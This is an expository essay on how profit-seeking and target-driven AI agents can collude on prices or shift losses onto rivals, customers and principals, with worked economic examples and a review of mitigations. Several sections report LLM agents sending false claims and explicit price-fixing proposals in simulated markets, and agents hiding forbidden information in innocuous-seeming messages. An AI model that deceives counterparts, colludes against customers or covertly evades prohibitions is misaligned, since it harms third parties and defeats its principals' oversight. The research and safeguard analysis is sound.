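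A price war would have worked better against the cheating rival, because a low enough price stopped it from cheating for ten periods. The agent never learned this, because reinforcement learning only strengthens choices that a model already tries. In each run, the agent tried a price war 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned to wage price wars in 49 of 50 runs, but needed 30 times as much experience.

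When the researchers replaced one in ten of the agent's responses to cheating with a price war, the agent learned to start price wars itself in all four runs. But two copies of the agent used price wars in only one of those runs to punish a 10 percent cut from the price they had settled on. So a firm's training data can include punishment without producing an agent that enforces high prices in a new situation.

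### What the audit would show for a satisficer

Tran and Yu didn't test agents with profit targets, but the duopoly example suggests what they would find. Suppose each firm makes 6 units, earns 72 and changes its output only if its profit is below 70. An auditor copies the market and makes firm A produce 9 units for one round. Firm B's profit drops to 54, so it changes its output because it missed its target, not to punish A.

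To interpret B's response, the auditor has to compare it with that of a firm that maximises its current profit. In a market where firms choose quantities, such a firm makes half a unit less for each extra unit its rival makes, so even a slight increase in B's output is an unusually aggressive response.

Whether A loses money depends on the target and on the outputs the firms can choose. In the next table, both firms use the same rule, and A returns to its own rule after the forced round. The gains are totals over all future rounds, with a discount factor of 0.95.

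| Target | Possible outputs | What B does next | A's gain from undercutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Any | Keeps making 6 | 180 |
| 70 | 6 or 8 | Switches to 8 | 0.4 |
| 70 | Whole numbers from 5 to 10 | Picks one at random | −91 on average |

With a target of 50, B is satisfied with 54 and A can keep its gain forever. With a target of 70 and only two output levels to choose from, A can undercut only by making 8. It gains 8 in profit in the first round and loses 8 in the second, when both make 8. Both then return to 6. A still comes out slightly ahead because the gain comes first.

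With six possible outputs, A's gain lasts only until B happens to make 8 or more. Both firms can then take a while to find outputs that satisfy them. By Tran and Yu's definition, only this last pair enforces its high price.

The verdict also depends on how the auditor runs the test. If the firms can produce only 6 or 8 and the auditor puts A back at 6 after the forced round, A earns 60 while B produces 8. A then switches to 8, and both earn 64 before they return to producing 6, so A's small gain becomes a loss of about 11.

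### Should an unintended response count as enforcement?

Tran and Yu apply the term to any response that makes undercutting unprofitable, "whatever rule produces it". There is a good case for this, because a rival loses the same amount whether a firm meant to punish it or was only pursuing a profit target. The agents trained against a cheating rival weren't trying to deter anyone either, and an auditor usually can't establish a program's intent.

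But tacit collusion also requires that the response be what stops firms from undercutting. Two satisficers that each earn 72 with a target of 70 have no reason to undercut. If B stopped responding, A would still make 6 units, whereas a maximising firm would increase its output to 9 once it learned that B had stopped. So satisficers' reactions can count as enforcement even when the firms aren't colluding.

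This changes if only one firm is a satisficer. Suppose A maximises its profit and has learned that undercutting B makes B change its output in ways that reduce A's profit. A then avoids undercutting because of B's response, just as it would if B had threatened it. B's profit target therefore helps keep the price high, even though B has no strategy for dealing with rivals.

An auditor could test whether firm B is a satisficer or deliberately punishes undercutting by changing its rival's behaviour and B's profit separately. In one copy of the market, A keeps making 6 units and the auditor charges B a one-off fee of 18. B's profit drops to 54, so a satisficer changes its output, while a punisher does not react because A has not undercut it. In another copy, A makes 9 units and the auditor pays B 18 to offset its loss. A satisficer keeps making 6 units, while a punisher responds to A's higher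 output.

This test works only if firms can observe each other's output. If they can't, a firm that wants to punish rivals for undercutting has to treat any unexplained fall in profit as a sign of undercutting, and may respond to the fee exactly as a satisficer would.

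## Who pays when two agents reach a deal?

The firms in the duopoly example never talk to each other, yet their customers lose more from the high price than the firms gain. Agents that negotiate can shift losses onto others more directly, through the terms of their contract. The losers may be rivals that the contract keeps out of the market, customers who had no part in the talks, or the agents' own principals.

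### A clause that closes the gap

Suppose the buyer and the seller in the trade example each have a fixed target of 24. The surplus is 40, so they are 8 short of agreement. The seller needs a price of at least 84, and the buyer will pay at most 76. The seller could save 10 by delivering at night, but the noise would cost the neighbours 20. If the contract allows night delivery, the seller's cost drops from 60 to 50, so it can accept a price as low as 74. Any price from 74 to 76 now satisfies both agents.

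| Target of each agent | Acceptable prices without the clause | Acceptable prices with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 78 to 82 | 68 to 82 |
| 24 | None | 74 to 76 |
| 26 | None | None |

Agents need the night-delivery clause to reach a deal only if their targets are above 20 and no higher than 25. Agents with targets of 18 don't need it but may still accept it. If the first package proposed is night delivery at a price of 75, both accept, since each gains 25. Two maximisers always want the clause, because it gives them 50 to divide instead of 40 and neither counts the neighbours' loss.

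When an agent misses a target its principal has fixed, it can't settle for less and has to look for more options, some of which will be clauses that make outsiders pay. The agent therefore has more reason to search for such clauses when the target is ambitious than when it is modest.

The Program on Negotiation's *Dealmaking* reports a suggestion from Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School that negotiators needn't abandon every deal that harms somebody, but should ask whether the agreement produces a net gain for society. In this example, the answer depends on what the deal is compared with. The deal with night delivery is worth 50 to the parties and harms the neighbours by 20, so it is 30 better than no deal but 10 worse than the same trade without the clause. An agent with a target of 24 can truthfully report that its only alternative was no deal, but that is true only because of the target.

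### Rivals that a contract keeps out

In 1987 the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed how a buyer and a seller can profit from a contract at the expense of a rival that has not yet entered the market. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* give an example in which a buyer values one unit of a good at 1 and the established seller, or incumbent, can make it for 1/2. A rival may appear later, with a cost equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

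Without a contract, the rival enters only if its cost is below 1/2, and it charges 1/2, the lowest price the incumbent could match. If no rival enters, the incumbent charges 1. The buyer therefore gains 1/2 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 1/4. The incumbent also averages 1/4.

Now suppose the two sign a contract before anyone knows the rival's cost. The buyer will pay 3/4 for the good, or 1/2 in damages if it buys elsewhere.

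1. A rival has to make up for the damages, so it can charge at most 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. It enters only if its cost is below 1/4.
2. The buyer pays 3/4 in total whether it stays or leaves, so it gains 1/4 for certain.
3. The incumbent collects 1/2 in damages a quarter of the time and earns 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 from supplying the good the rest of the time. Its average is 1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 5/16.

| Average gain | Buyer | Incumbent | Rival | Total |
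|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 8/32 | 8/32 | 4/32 | 20/32 |
| Contract | 8/32 | 10/32 | 1/32 | 19/32 |

The rival loses 3/32. The incumbent gains two thirds of that, and the rest is wasted because the incumbent now supplies the good when a rival with a cost between 1/4 and 1/2 would have made it more cheaply. The buyer agrees to give up cheap suppliers because the incumbent compensates it with a lower price, funded by the rival's loss.

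A maximising buyer is indifferent between signing and not signing, but a buyer's agent with a threshold of 1/4 has a reason to sign, because the contract always meets that threshold and waiting for a rival meets it only half the time. If the agent's threshold is only 0.2, the incumbent can raise the price to 0.8 and earn another 0.05 in average profit, all of it from the buyer. The rival is no worse off, because the most profitable damages still keep out every rival with a cost above 1/4.

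The result depends on whether the parties can renegotiate later. Suppose a rival with a cost of 0.4 enters. If the incumbent enforces the contract, it supplies the good and earns 0.25. If it cuts the damages to 0.3, the rival can charge 0.45 and earn 0.05, the buyer still pays 0.75 in total, and the incumbent collects 0.3. Two software agents that can rewrite a contract in seconds have a strong incentive to do this. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, show that renegotiation overturns Aghion and Bolton's result, but that the result holds again if the model also includes investment in the trading relationship. In their model, the buyer and seller set damages too high for society when the rival has market power and the buyer and seller can both observe the seller's cost but couldn't prove it in court.

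High damages can also defeat their own purpose. Moen and Riis point out that if entering the market is expensive, a breach penalty makes rivals less likely to enter, and if none enters, nobody pays the penalty. Suppose the rival must spend 0.05 before it learns its cost. The rival expects to earn 0.125 without the contract but only about 0.03 with it, so it stays out. The incumbent then earns 0.25, no more than without a contract. The incumbent would do better with damages of about 0.43, because the rival would still find entry worthwhile.

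A seller with many customers can keep rivals out more cheaply. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) describes a monopoly with 100 customers and a potential rival that needs 15 of them to operate efficiently. If 86 customers sign agreements not to buy from anyone else, only 14 are left and the rival doesn't enter. A customer that expects the others to sign expects no rival to enter, so it loses nothing by signing.

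A customer may sign for a small payment even when its signature decides whether the rival can enter. Suppose each customer would save 10 if the rival entered, and 85 have already signed. If the next signature keeps the rival out, it costs the remaining 15 customers 150 in total. The signer bears only 10 of that, so a purchasing agent that compares only its own principal's gain and loss will accept a payment of 11.

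### Customers who are not at the table

Negotiation courses usually advise negotiators to add issues, because a package of terms can leave both sides better off than a compromise on each one. Bazerman taught this for three decades. In 1997 he and James Gillespie gave the name "parasitic integration" to packages whose extra value is taken from someone outside the talks. *Pay-for-Monopoly?* (Rafiq and Bazerman, 2019) applies the idea to drug companies that pay competitors to stay out of the market.

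These payments arise from patent disputes. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a generic copy of a drug before the patents expire has to assert that it isn't infringing them. The maker of the branded drug can sue, which suspends approval of the copy for 30 months. The first generic company to challenge a patent successfully gets 180 days with only the branded drug as competition.

Schering-Plough sold K-Dur, a drug with a near monopoly, and sued Upsher-Smith, which was preparing a generic version. In their settlement, Upsher-Smith agreed to delay its generic for most of the patent's remaining life, and Schering-Plough paid it $60 million for five unrelated products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition authority, challenged the deal in 2001. Rafiq and Bazerman consider such side deals disguised payments for delay.

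The market in the duopoly example shows how both companies can gain. A brand-name company earns 144 a year when it has this market to itself. Once a generic enters, each company earns 64 a year. Suppose the patent has ten years left and each side has an even chance in court. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the trial is instant and free, neither company minds risk, and future money counts as much as present money.

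- A trial gives the generic company five years on the market on average, worth 320 to it. Those years cost the brand-name company 5 × 80 = 400.
- If the generic company stays out for all ten years in return for 360, each company is 40 better off than it would be on average after a trial.
- Customers lose 56 for each year of competition they miss, or 280 in total.

A settlement that let the generic in after five years, with no payment, would on average leave everyone where a trial would. The payment makes the delay worthwhile.

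Economists who defended these settlements replied that a payment could also bring a generic to market sooner. Suppose the brand-name company would give up an extra 100 to avoid the trial, because it dislikes risk or faces large legal bills, and the generic company overestimates its chance of winning, putting it at 64 percent. The generic company wants at least 6.4 years on the market, and the brand-name company will allow at most 6.25, so they can't agree on a date alone. If the brand-name company adds 59 in cash, both can accept 5.5 years, which gives customers half a year more of the generic than a trial would on average.

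The two companies could choose that settlement, but they have little reason to. By their own estimates, it would give them a joint gain of about 2, compared with about 90 from complete delay.

Rafiq and Bazerman also accept that a settlement with a payment could help customers, but think this very unlikely. They cite psychological findings that people facing a loss tend to take risks and that owners tend to overvalue what they own. The brand-name company stands to lose its market and owns the patent, so it should be the less cautious and more optimistic side, but the defence depends on the reverse. Findings about individuals are weak evidence about companies with legal departments. Their other evidence is more persuasive. They know of no such settlement with a net payment from the generic company to the brand-name one, and side deals of this kind are almost unknown outside these disputes.

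Bazerman isn't neutral, since he testified as an expert for the government in its case against the drug maker Impax, according to the FTC transcript. But a 2016 research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *'Pay to Delay' Settlements in Patent Litigation*, also reports that negotiated settlements appear to delay generic drugs and raise prices. In 2010 the FTC estimated that these settlements cost consumers $3.5 billion a year.

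The US Supreme Court ruled in 2013, in *FTC v. Actavis*, that such payments are neither automatically illegal nor automatically protected by the patent. Courts have to weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. They compare the size of the payment with the legal costs it avoids, and consider whether it buys a real service.

A negotiating agent has the same difficulty as the courts but less information. In the trade example, night delivery adds 10 to the surplus, and a later delivery date that suits both factories might add the same amount. The agent's own payoff is identical in the two cases.

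People who review contracts can also miss the harm a deal does to outsiders. Merck sold two slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller company, Ovation, and kept making them under contract. Ovation then raised the prices at least tenfold, and Merck avoided most of the bad publicity. The Program on Negotiation describes an experiment that Bazerman and three colleagues modelled on this case. Participants who saw only one version of the story were more forgiving of a price rise that followed a sale than of a smaller rise by the original owner. Another group saw both versions side by side and recognised the indirect rise as an ethical problem. An auditor who reads one contract at a time has no such comparison and may miss the problem, as the first group did.

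### Principals whose agents collude against them

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) analyses collusion within an organisation. An owner employs a worker and a supervisor, whose job is to find out how productive the worker is. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the worker can do the job easily, and can hide evidence but not forge it. The owner would use that proof to pay the worker less, so the worker has a reason to bribe the supervisor to hide it.

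A purchase can have the same structure. Suppose the buyer in the trade example doesn't know whether the seller's cost is 60 or 80. It will pay 80 unless its purchasing agent proves that the cost is 60, and then it will pay 60. A seller with a cost of 60 gains 20 from the agent's silence and can offer up to 20 for it. To outbid the seller, the buyer has to reward the agent with 20 for the evidence, which uses up everything the evidence would save. Bribery is usually less efficient than this. If hiding a bribe wastes half of it, a reward of 10 is enough and the buyer keeps the other 10. In Tirole's model, the owner can also give workers weaker incentives, which leaves less to hide but reduces their effort.

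A fixed target can make this kind of collusion easy to overlook. Suppose the principal asks for a gain of at least 15, and the agent could buy at 80. It pays 85 instead and takes 3 from the seller. The seller gains 22 instead of 20, the agent gains 3, and the principal gains exactly the 15 it asked for. Because the purchase meets the target, the principal has no obvious reason to investigate. The price alone can't distinguish this agent from an honest one that stopped at the first acceptable offer, or from one that bargained badly. (The loss-making contracts that some language models accepted are easier to spot, because they break the principal's stated limit.)

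A software agent can't keep a bribe, but its designer may reward it for something other than the principal's gain. If the designer scores a buyer's agent on the number or speed of its deals, the seller's agent could offer immediate agreement in return for a higher price. Both agents would score well, and the buyer would pay the difference.

### Price-fixing by email

Agents that negotiate in ordinary language can propose a cartel outright. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) looked for such proposals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market from Andon Labs. Each run usually had four language-model agents operating competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day in fees and set its own prices. The agents could see each other's prices and stock, send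 each other money or goods, and exchange private emails. They were instructed to run a profitable business, with no instructions for or against deception or collusion.

The researchers had a language model classify all 2,583 emails from 20 runs, and they checked factual claims against the simulator's records. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat, or an attempt to coordinate retail prices or divide up customers. They didn't count independently matching a rival's price or pooling orders to meet a supplier's minimum.

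By this standard, 12.6 percent of the emails were misaligned, and every run had some. About 65 percent of the misaligned emails contained false claims, and about 21 percent involved collusion. The collusion figure amounts to roughly 70 emails, or 2 to 3 percent of all emails.

These two kinds of email harm different people. An agent that falsely claims to have made a payment can cost the other agent's principal money, and false claims about past payments were the most common type. An agreement on retail prices would cost customers money. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to Gemini 3 Pro that it and two others had been discussing how to keep margins healthy, suggested $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and offered to share supplier contacts. The misaligned emails from Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were heavily concentrated on explicit proposals like this one, unlike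 those from the other models.

The collusive emails also look more deliberate than the false claims. The researchers had summaries of the sender's reasoning for 218 misaligned emails. In 33 of these summaries, the agent explicitly formed the misaligned intention, mostly to collude. The main classifier found no such intention in the 131 summaries behind false claims. Many false claims may therefore be mistakes, although a summary can omit an intention that the agent had.

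The study can't show whether customers paid more. Li and colleagues classified what agents wrote, even if the recipient ignored it. They also measured how often agents kept promises to transfer money or goods, and found that agents kept 56.9 percent of those made in misaligned emails, compared with 31.5 percent in neutral ones. This suggests that agents acted on at least some of what they wrote in misaligned emails, but it doesn't show whether they kept to the prices they discussed.

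The 12.6 percent is also uncertain. Repeating the whole classification with language models from two other companies gave 11.5 and 10.4 percent. On 50 emails labelled by one of the researchers, the first step of the main classifier caught only 57 percent of those the researcher considered misaligned and wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the rest. The true rate could therefore be higher than all three estimates.

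If agents look for harmful options when they fall short of a target, they should misbehave more when their income is falling. Li and colleagues found no sign of this, but only 196 emails were suitable for the test, and the result is compatible with anything from a large decrease to a large increase in misbehaviour. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when stock was low, though this link was weaker when the other two models classified the emails. The most robust predictor was the other side's behaviour. If one of the last five emails from a counterparty was misaligned, the odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high. The classifier treated a refusal to collude as good behaviour, so merely answering a proposal did not count against an agent. The researchers warn that these are associations, and none of the agents had a profit target to compare with its earnings.

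### Sellers with a chat channel

Collusive messages were far more common in a simulated auction with a chat channel. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes games between three buyers and three sellers, all language models. Over eight rounds, the agents submitted sealed bids and asking prices, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint. The prompt told every agent to maximise its total profit. It compared the chat to WhatsApp and said that agents could stay silent, but didn't suggest any use for the chat.

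Under this pricing rule, a seller whose buyer bids 90 trades at 75 if it asks 60 and at 85 if it asks 80. A seller earns more by asking more, unless a rival that asks less takes the buyer, so the sellers gain if they all agree not to ask less than some price. In many games they did that. Some sellers proposed a minimum price, while others took turns asking the least so that each got a share of the trades. One Grok 4 agent told another seller to sit out a round.

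OpenAI's o3 model read the records and scored each game for illegality from 0 to 10. The share of games that scored 7 or more varied widely between models:

| Model | Games scoring 7 or more |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71% |
| o4-mini | 62% |
| o3 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 23% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 19% |

These percentages are hard to interpret. The judge was one of the models under test, and the post reports no check against human judgement. Some of the evidence it accepted consisted of a buyer and a seller agreeing on matching prices. Such an agreement may break the rules of a sealed auction and shut out other sellers, but in most markets it is an ordinary negotiation. The post also gives no prices from games without the chat, so it doesn't show how much the messages cost buyers. All of the models date from 2025 and have successors.

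The prompt may also have contributed. It described each agent as purely an execution algorithm, with a separate system handling risk checks. An agent could take this to mean that it was not responsible for legality. The post leaves the obvious comparison, a prompt that forbids agents to coordinate prices, for future work.

In both experiments, the agents were told to make a profit, not to reach a particular figure. A message could matter even more to agents with targets. In Dixon's simulation, dissatisfied firms found the joint maximum only by chance. With a chat channel, one firm in the duopoly example can suggest 6 units each. If both firms have a target of 70, neither has a reason to cheat on that agreement, whereas a maximising firm would have one.

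## What lowers the risk of collusion and of harm to third parties?

Firms can restrain their own agents, marketplaces can change how offers and messages are exchanged, and governments can change what firms are liable for. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, also sorts controls by who can apply them. A company can control every agent it runs, but it needs shared rules once its agents deal with another company's, and on the open internet no central authority sets such rules. The firm best placed to restrain an agent that keeps prices high also profits from those prices, which makes collusion harder to control.

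### Checks on the agent's own deals

The simplest safeguard is ordinary code that calculates each contract's expected profit and blocks any acceptance below the reservation value. It would stop a buyer's agent from paying 2,600 for goods it can expect to resell for about 2,400. Liang and Xu's weakest models made this kind of mistake despite their instructions.

The check has to cover more than the price. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems through which agents hire and pay each other without a central platform, requires an expected payoff at least as high as the outside option, after costs, penalties and the risk of not being paid. For example, if a buyer pays 85 in advance for a good worth 100 to it, and one seller in five never delivers, its expected gain is 0.8 × 100 − 85 = −5. The check should block this deal even though the price is below the good's value.

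The principal has to supply these values and probabilities, and pessimistic estimates will block good deals. The check also does not protect third parties. A cartel's deals all pass, because its members profit from every sale.

A principal can go further and tie the agent's threshold to the principal's alternatives. Suppose a good is worth 100 to a buyer and a second supplier offers it for 90. The buyer's agent then insists on a gain of at least 10, and lowers that to 5 if the second supplier's price rises to 95. Unlike a fixed target of 25, this threshold doesn't make the agent reject a deal that beats the buyer's alternatives. The main drawback is the time it takes to keep the quotes up to date.

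Such a threshold doesn't protect a buyer when prices are high across the whole market. If two sellers both ask 95, the buyer's best alternative to each is the other, so the buyer accepts 95. The choice of alternative matters even more for a seller, because a firm that insists on earning what other firms earn is following the rule that led to collusion in Dixon's model. A seller's threshold should therefore depend on its own costs and on other uses for its goods, not on other firms' profits.

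### Is an agent with a modest target safer?

The argument for non-maximising agents is that they stop bargaining for more once they have enough, so they have less reason to search for harmful terms such as the night-delivery clause.

But competition protects customers only because sellers try to earn more than they already do. In the duopoly example, two firms with a target of 50 are satisfied with a price of 12 and keep it there even without a threat of retaliation. Modest targets make agents less likely to look for harmful clauses, but they don't bring a high price down.

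High targets are worse, since two firms that each insist on 70 can't both be satisfied at the competitive price. One rule is to set no target above the competitive profit of 64, but following it requires knowing how that profit changes with demand. If demand weakens slightly, so that the price is 23 minus total output instead of 24 minus total output, the competitive profit falls to about 58.8 and the joint maximum to about 66.1. A target of 64 that nobody has updated now lies between them and can favour collusion. The lowest price that satisfies both firms is about 9.44, which is 23 percent above the new competitive price of 7.67.

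Telling each firm to earn exactly 64 doesn't solve the problem either. Two such firms would move away from making 6 units each, because each would then earn 72. But they can both earn 64 by making either 8 units each or 4 units each, and making 4 each raises the price to 16.

A tie-breaking rule looks more promising. If a firm picks the largest output that still earns its target of 64, it makes 13 units when its rival makes 6, and earns 65, so both making 6 can't last. Both making 8 can last, because neither could make more and still earn 64. This result comes from one example, and a satisfied firm would still have little reason to look for cheaper ways to produce.

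The evidence for limiting targets is mostly mathematical. In the Jena experiment, people's targets rose above the competitive profit, but their output didn't fall. A limit matters more for software than for people, because software can't lower a target its principal has fixed.

### Limits on what the agent may impose on others

A principal can forbid its agent from agreeing to night delivery, or deduct the neighbours' loss of 20 from the agent's score. Night delivery saves the seller only 10, so an agent that bears the loss won't propose it. But if both agents still have fixed targets of 24, the talks fail and the whole surplus of 40 is lost. These limits therefore work best when the targets can be lowered.

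Recognising the harm in advance is harder, because the agent's own payoff doesn't reflect it. A principal could have a person review certain types of clause, such as exclusive supply, penalties for buying elsewhere and payments to a competitor. Review slows the agent down, and many of these clauses will be harmless.

To lower the risk of collusion, a principal can explicitly prohibit it. *AI and collusion* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, suggests that firms using language models for pricing consider "explicit anti-collusion constraints" and stress tests of their prompts. The wording of a prompt affects behaviour. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, prices were lower when the prompt included a reminder that undercutting increases sales, though they stayed above the competitive level.

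Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, compared two prompts in a small simulation where two firms running Google's Gemini chose quantities of two products. When the prompt was about efficiency, each firm took over one product within two rounds, but when it was about dominating the competitor, they specialised only partly, and only by the fifth round. Jain and Kiran call the specialisation market division, but they report no prices or profits, and firms can also specialise for innocent reasons. The competitive prompt told each firm to outperform its rival. In the duopoly example, that goal would push the price to zero, so principals are unlikely to choose it voluntarily.

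A prohibition may also change only what agents write openly. The CMA cites an experiment in which agents that were told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather.

### Settings that help in a negotiation but keep prices high

Some ways to make an agent a better bargainer also make it a better partner in collusion.

| Setting | When the agent negotiates a deal | When sellers' agents set competing prices |
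|---|---|---|
| A patient profile | A buyer with a real discount factor of 0.7 gains 21.05 instead of 10.81 if the seller believes it is 0.9 | Two patient agents charged 1.80 in Keppo and colleagues' market, and two myopic ones 1.47 |
| A high fixed target | A seller that insists on 25 gets it from a flexible buyer, instead of 18.95 | Two firms that insist on 70 need a price of at least 10, instead of 8 |
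| Matching the other side's moves | A stubborn counterpart can't wear the agent down | Undercutting can lose money if the rival matches the cut |

A company that uses one agent both to buy supplies and to set prices against rivals should therefore give it separate instructions for each job. Patience in buying costs only the supplier. A short horizon in pricing brings prices down, but it also reduces the company's profit, so the company has little reason to choose a short horizon unless a regulator or marketplace asks for it.

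### Learning methods that can't sustain collusion

In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) identify a class of learning programs that end up near the competitive price when they play each other. These programs stop repeating choices that have nearly always turned out worse than some alternative.

Let r_s(a) be the payoff that action a brought, or would have brought, in round s. After t rounds, a is δ-dominated if there is another action b such that

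r_s(a) ≥ r_s(b) in at most δ · t of the t rounds.

An action a is δ-dominated by another action b if a has done at least as well as b in at most a share δ of the rounds so far. With δ at 0.01, that is at most 10 of the first 1,000 rounds. A learner is domination-avoiding if, for any small share ε, there is a positive δ such that the learner plays δ-dominated actions in at most a share ε of rounds in the long run, whatever the other players do.

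Nisan and Zerah prove a theorem about any game with finitely many players and actions. If every player is domination-avoiding, they almost never play actions that repeated elimination would remove. In repeated elimination, one deletes every action that some other action always beats, then does the same in the smaller game that is left, and so on. In the duopoly example, with whole-number outputs from 0 to 12, this goes as follows:

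1. Whatever the rival makes, 6 units earn more than any smaller output. Both firms learn to stop making 0 to 5.
2. Once the rival makes at least 6, making 9 earns more than making 10, 11 or 12, so those go too.
3. Once the rival makes between 6 and 9, making 7 always earns more than making 6. The firms abandon 6, the output that maximises their joint profit.

Only outputs of 7, 8 and 9 remain. Both firms could still make 7 and sell at 10, but with finer steps between outputs, the remaining range narrows toward 8.

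The proof shows that learners drop actions in the same way as in the three steps above. Suppose action b beats action a against every action the rivals keep playing in the long run. Then a can do as well as b only in rounds when a rival plays an action it has mostly abandoned. The share of such rounds shrinks toward zero, so a becomes δ-dominated and the learner drops it. Each dropped action can cause another to be dropped.

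Nisan and Zerah study pricing in the same type of market as Calvano and colleagues, with two identical sellers and a fixed list of prices that extends above and below the competitive price. They prove that both sellers end up within two steps of the competitive price in almost every round. If the listed prices are 0.05 apart and the competitive price is 1.47, this range is about 1.37 to 1.57. In million-round simulations, two standard methods from the class settled at the competitive price.

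Having no "external regret", a more familiar guarantee, is too weak to prevent high prices. A learner has no external regret if no single fixed action would have earned it more on average. Suppose two sellers with no costs share customers who must buy from one of them, and the competitive price is 2. Both charge 10 in 99 percent of rounds and 1,000 in the rest, always at the same time, so each earns 9.95 a round on average. With Nisan and Zerah's demand formula, a seller that always charged 8 would earn only about 7.1, because it would no longer earn the high price in the rare rounds at 1,000. The best fixed price, about 993, would win nearly all the customers in those rounds but still earn only about 9.92 on average. The sellers therefore have no external regret, even though their prices are at least five times the competitive one. Domination-avoiding sellers would stop charging 1,000, because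 993 always does better, and then stop charging 10, because 8 does better once nobody charges 1,000.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **No foresight.** A Q-learning program can learn that a price cut today leads to low profits later, and refrain from it. A domination-avoiding learner can't keep choosing an action that is worse now for the sake of later rounds. Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limitation, because sufficiently clever agents fall outside the class.
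- **Everyone belongs to the class.** If one seller in Calvano and colleagues' market holds its price at 1.65, a rival that cares only about today's profit does best at about 1.55, so both prices stay above 1.47.
- **Unlimited time.** The theorem describes the long run and doesn't say how many rounds the process takes.

Satisficers also fall outside the class, so the proof doesn't cover them. For example, a firm with a profit target of 70 keeps making 6 units and earning 72, although 9 units would have earned 81 in every round. The proof also gives no guarantee about a language model that sets prices from a prompt, especially if the prompt asks for long-run profit. A firm could let the language model handle conversations and leave prices to a domination-avoiding program, but it would give up the chance of collusive profits.

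### Changing how offers reach the buyer

In Magentic Marketplace, assistants usually paid the first business that answered. The marketplace could remove this reward for speed by holding all proposals until a deadline and showing them together in random order. If each seller's price is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100, a buyer that accepts the lowest offer pays an average of 80 with one proposal, 73.3 with two, 70 with three and 68 with four. If waiting for each extra proposal costs the buyer 3, it is worth waiting for a third but not a fourth.

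The evidence for this remedy is indirect. The leading models showed no general preference for the first of several identical businesses in a list, but that list contained names rather than priced proposals.

The marketplace should show each seller's proposals to the buyer but not to rival sellers, because firms must be more patient to sustain collusion when they are less likely to notice an undercut. A public record of past prices helps a buyer see whether its agent overpaid, but it also helps sellers detect who undercut the collusive price.

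Marketplaces can also restrict messages, for example by letting sellers' agents write to buyers but not to each other. In the auction games that had a chat channel, sellers used it to agree on minimum prices. Banning messages between sellers would also prevent useful cooperation, such as pooling orders to meet a supplier's minimum order size.

### Varied models

The CMA cites Keppo and colleagues' experiments as evidence that having more agents, and more varied ones, reduces the risk of collusion. Variety may be hard to achieve. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 percent of the global market for AI agents in May 2026, according to *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence. Competing firms will therefore often use the same supplier.

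Buying models from different suppliers may not be enough either. Prices barely fell in those experiments when the agents differed only in model size, so two firms that use different models but instruct them both to be patient could still keep prices high. No firm can create variety on its own, and a firm that gains from high prices has no reason to try.

### Measuring what a coalition could gain

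Instead of prescribing a design, a marketplace could set a limit on what agents can gain by acting together. Sun and colleagues define collusion resistance with two numbers, a coalition size τ and a gain B. Let C be a coalition of at most τ participants, σ* the strategies that the designer intends everyone to use, σ_C the coalition's own strategies and h the rule that turns strategies into outcomes. The payoff of participant i is u_i. A market is (τ, B)-collusion-resistant if, for every such coalition and every strategy open to it,

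E[ Σ u_i(h(σ_C, σ*_others)) ] − E[ Σ u_i(h(σ*)) ] ≤ B,

where both sums cover the members of C. The first term is what the coalition expects when it coordinates and everyone else behaves as intended. The second is what it expects when its members do so too.

Suppose three sellers with costs of 60 compete for a buyer who values the good at 100, and each is supposed to ask 60. If two of them agree to ask 100, the third makes the sale and the two gain nothing. If all three agree, they gain 40 between them. The market is (2, 0)-resistant, but B is 40 for coalitions of three. If the marketplace caps the price at 70, B drops to 10, but the cap also excludes any honest seller whose costs are above 70.

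A claim that a design resists collusion therefore means little unless it states the coalition size. Sun and colleagues examined classical designs, including auctions that stop one bidder from profiting by posing as several. The guarantees they found held only for a coalition size of one (τ = 1), which covers one participant with many identities but not two firms that cooperate.

The standard also counts only what the coalition gains. When the two firms in the duopoly example cut output from 8 to 6 units each, they gain 16 together and their customers lose 56. A regulator would need a second limit, on losses to outsiders, to take the customers' loss into account. Both parts of the calculation also require known payoffs and agreement on the intended behaviour. If the designer treats 6 units each as the intended strategy, the firms' gain from producing that amount counts as zero.

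### Where competition law draws the line

US and EU competition law concerns how firms arrived at their prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without going as far as an agreement. The CMA describes the equivalent UK prohibition in similar terms.

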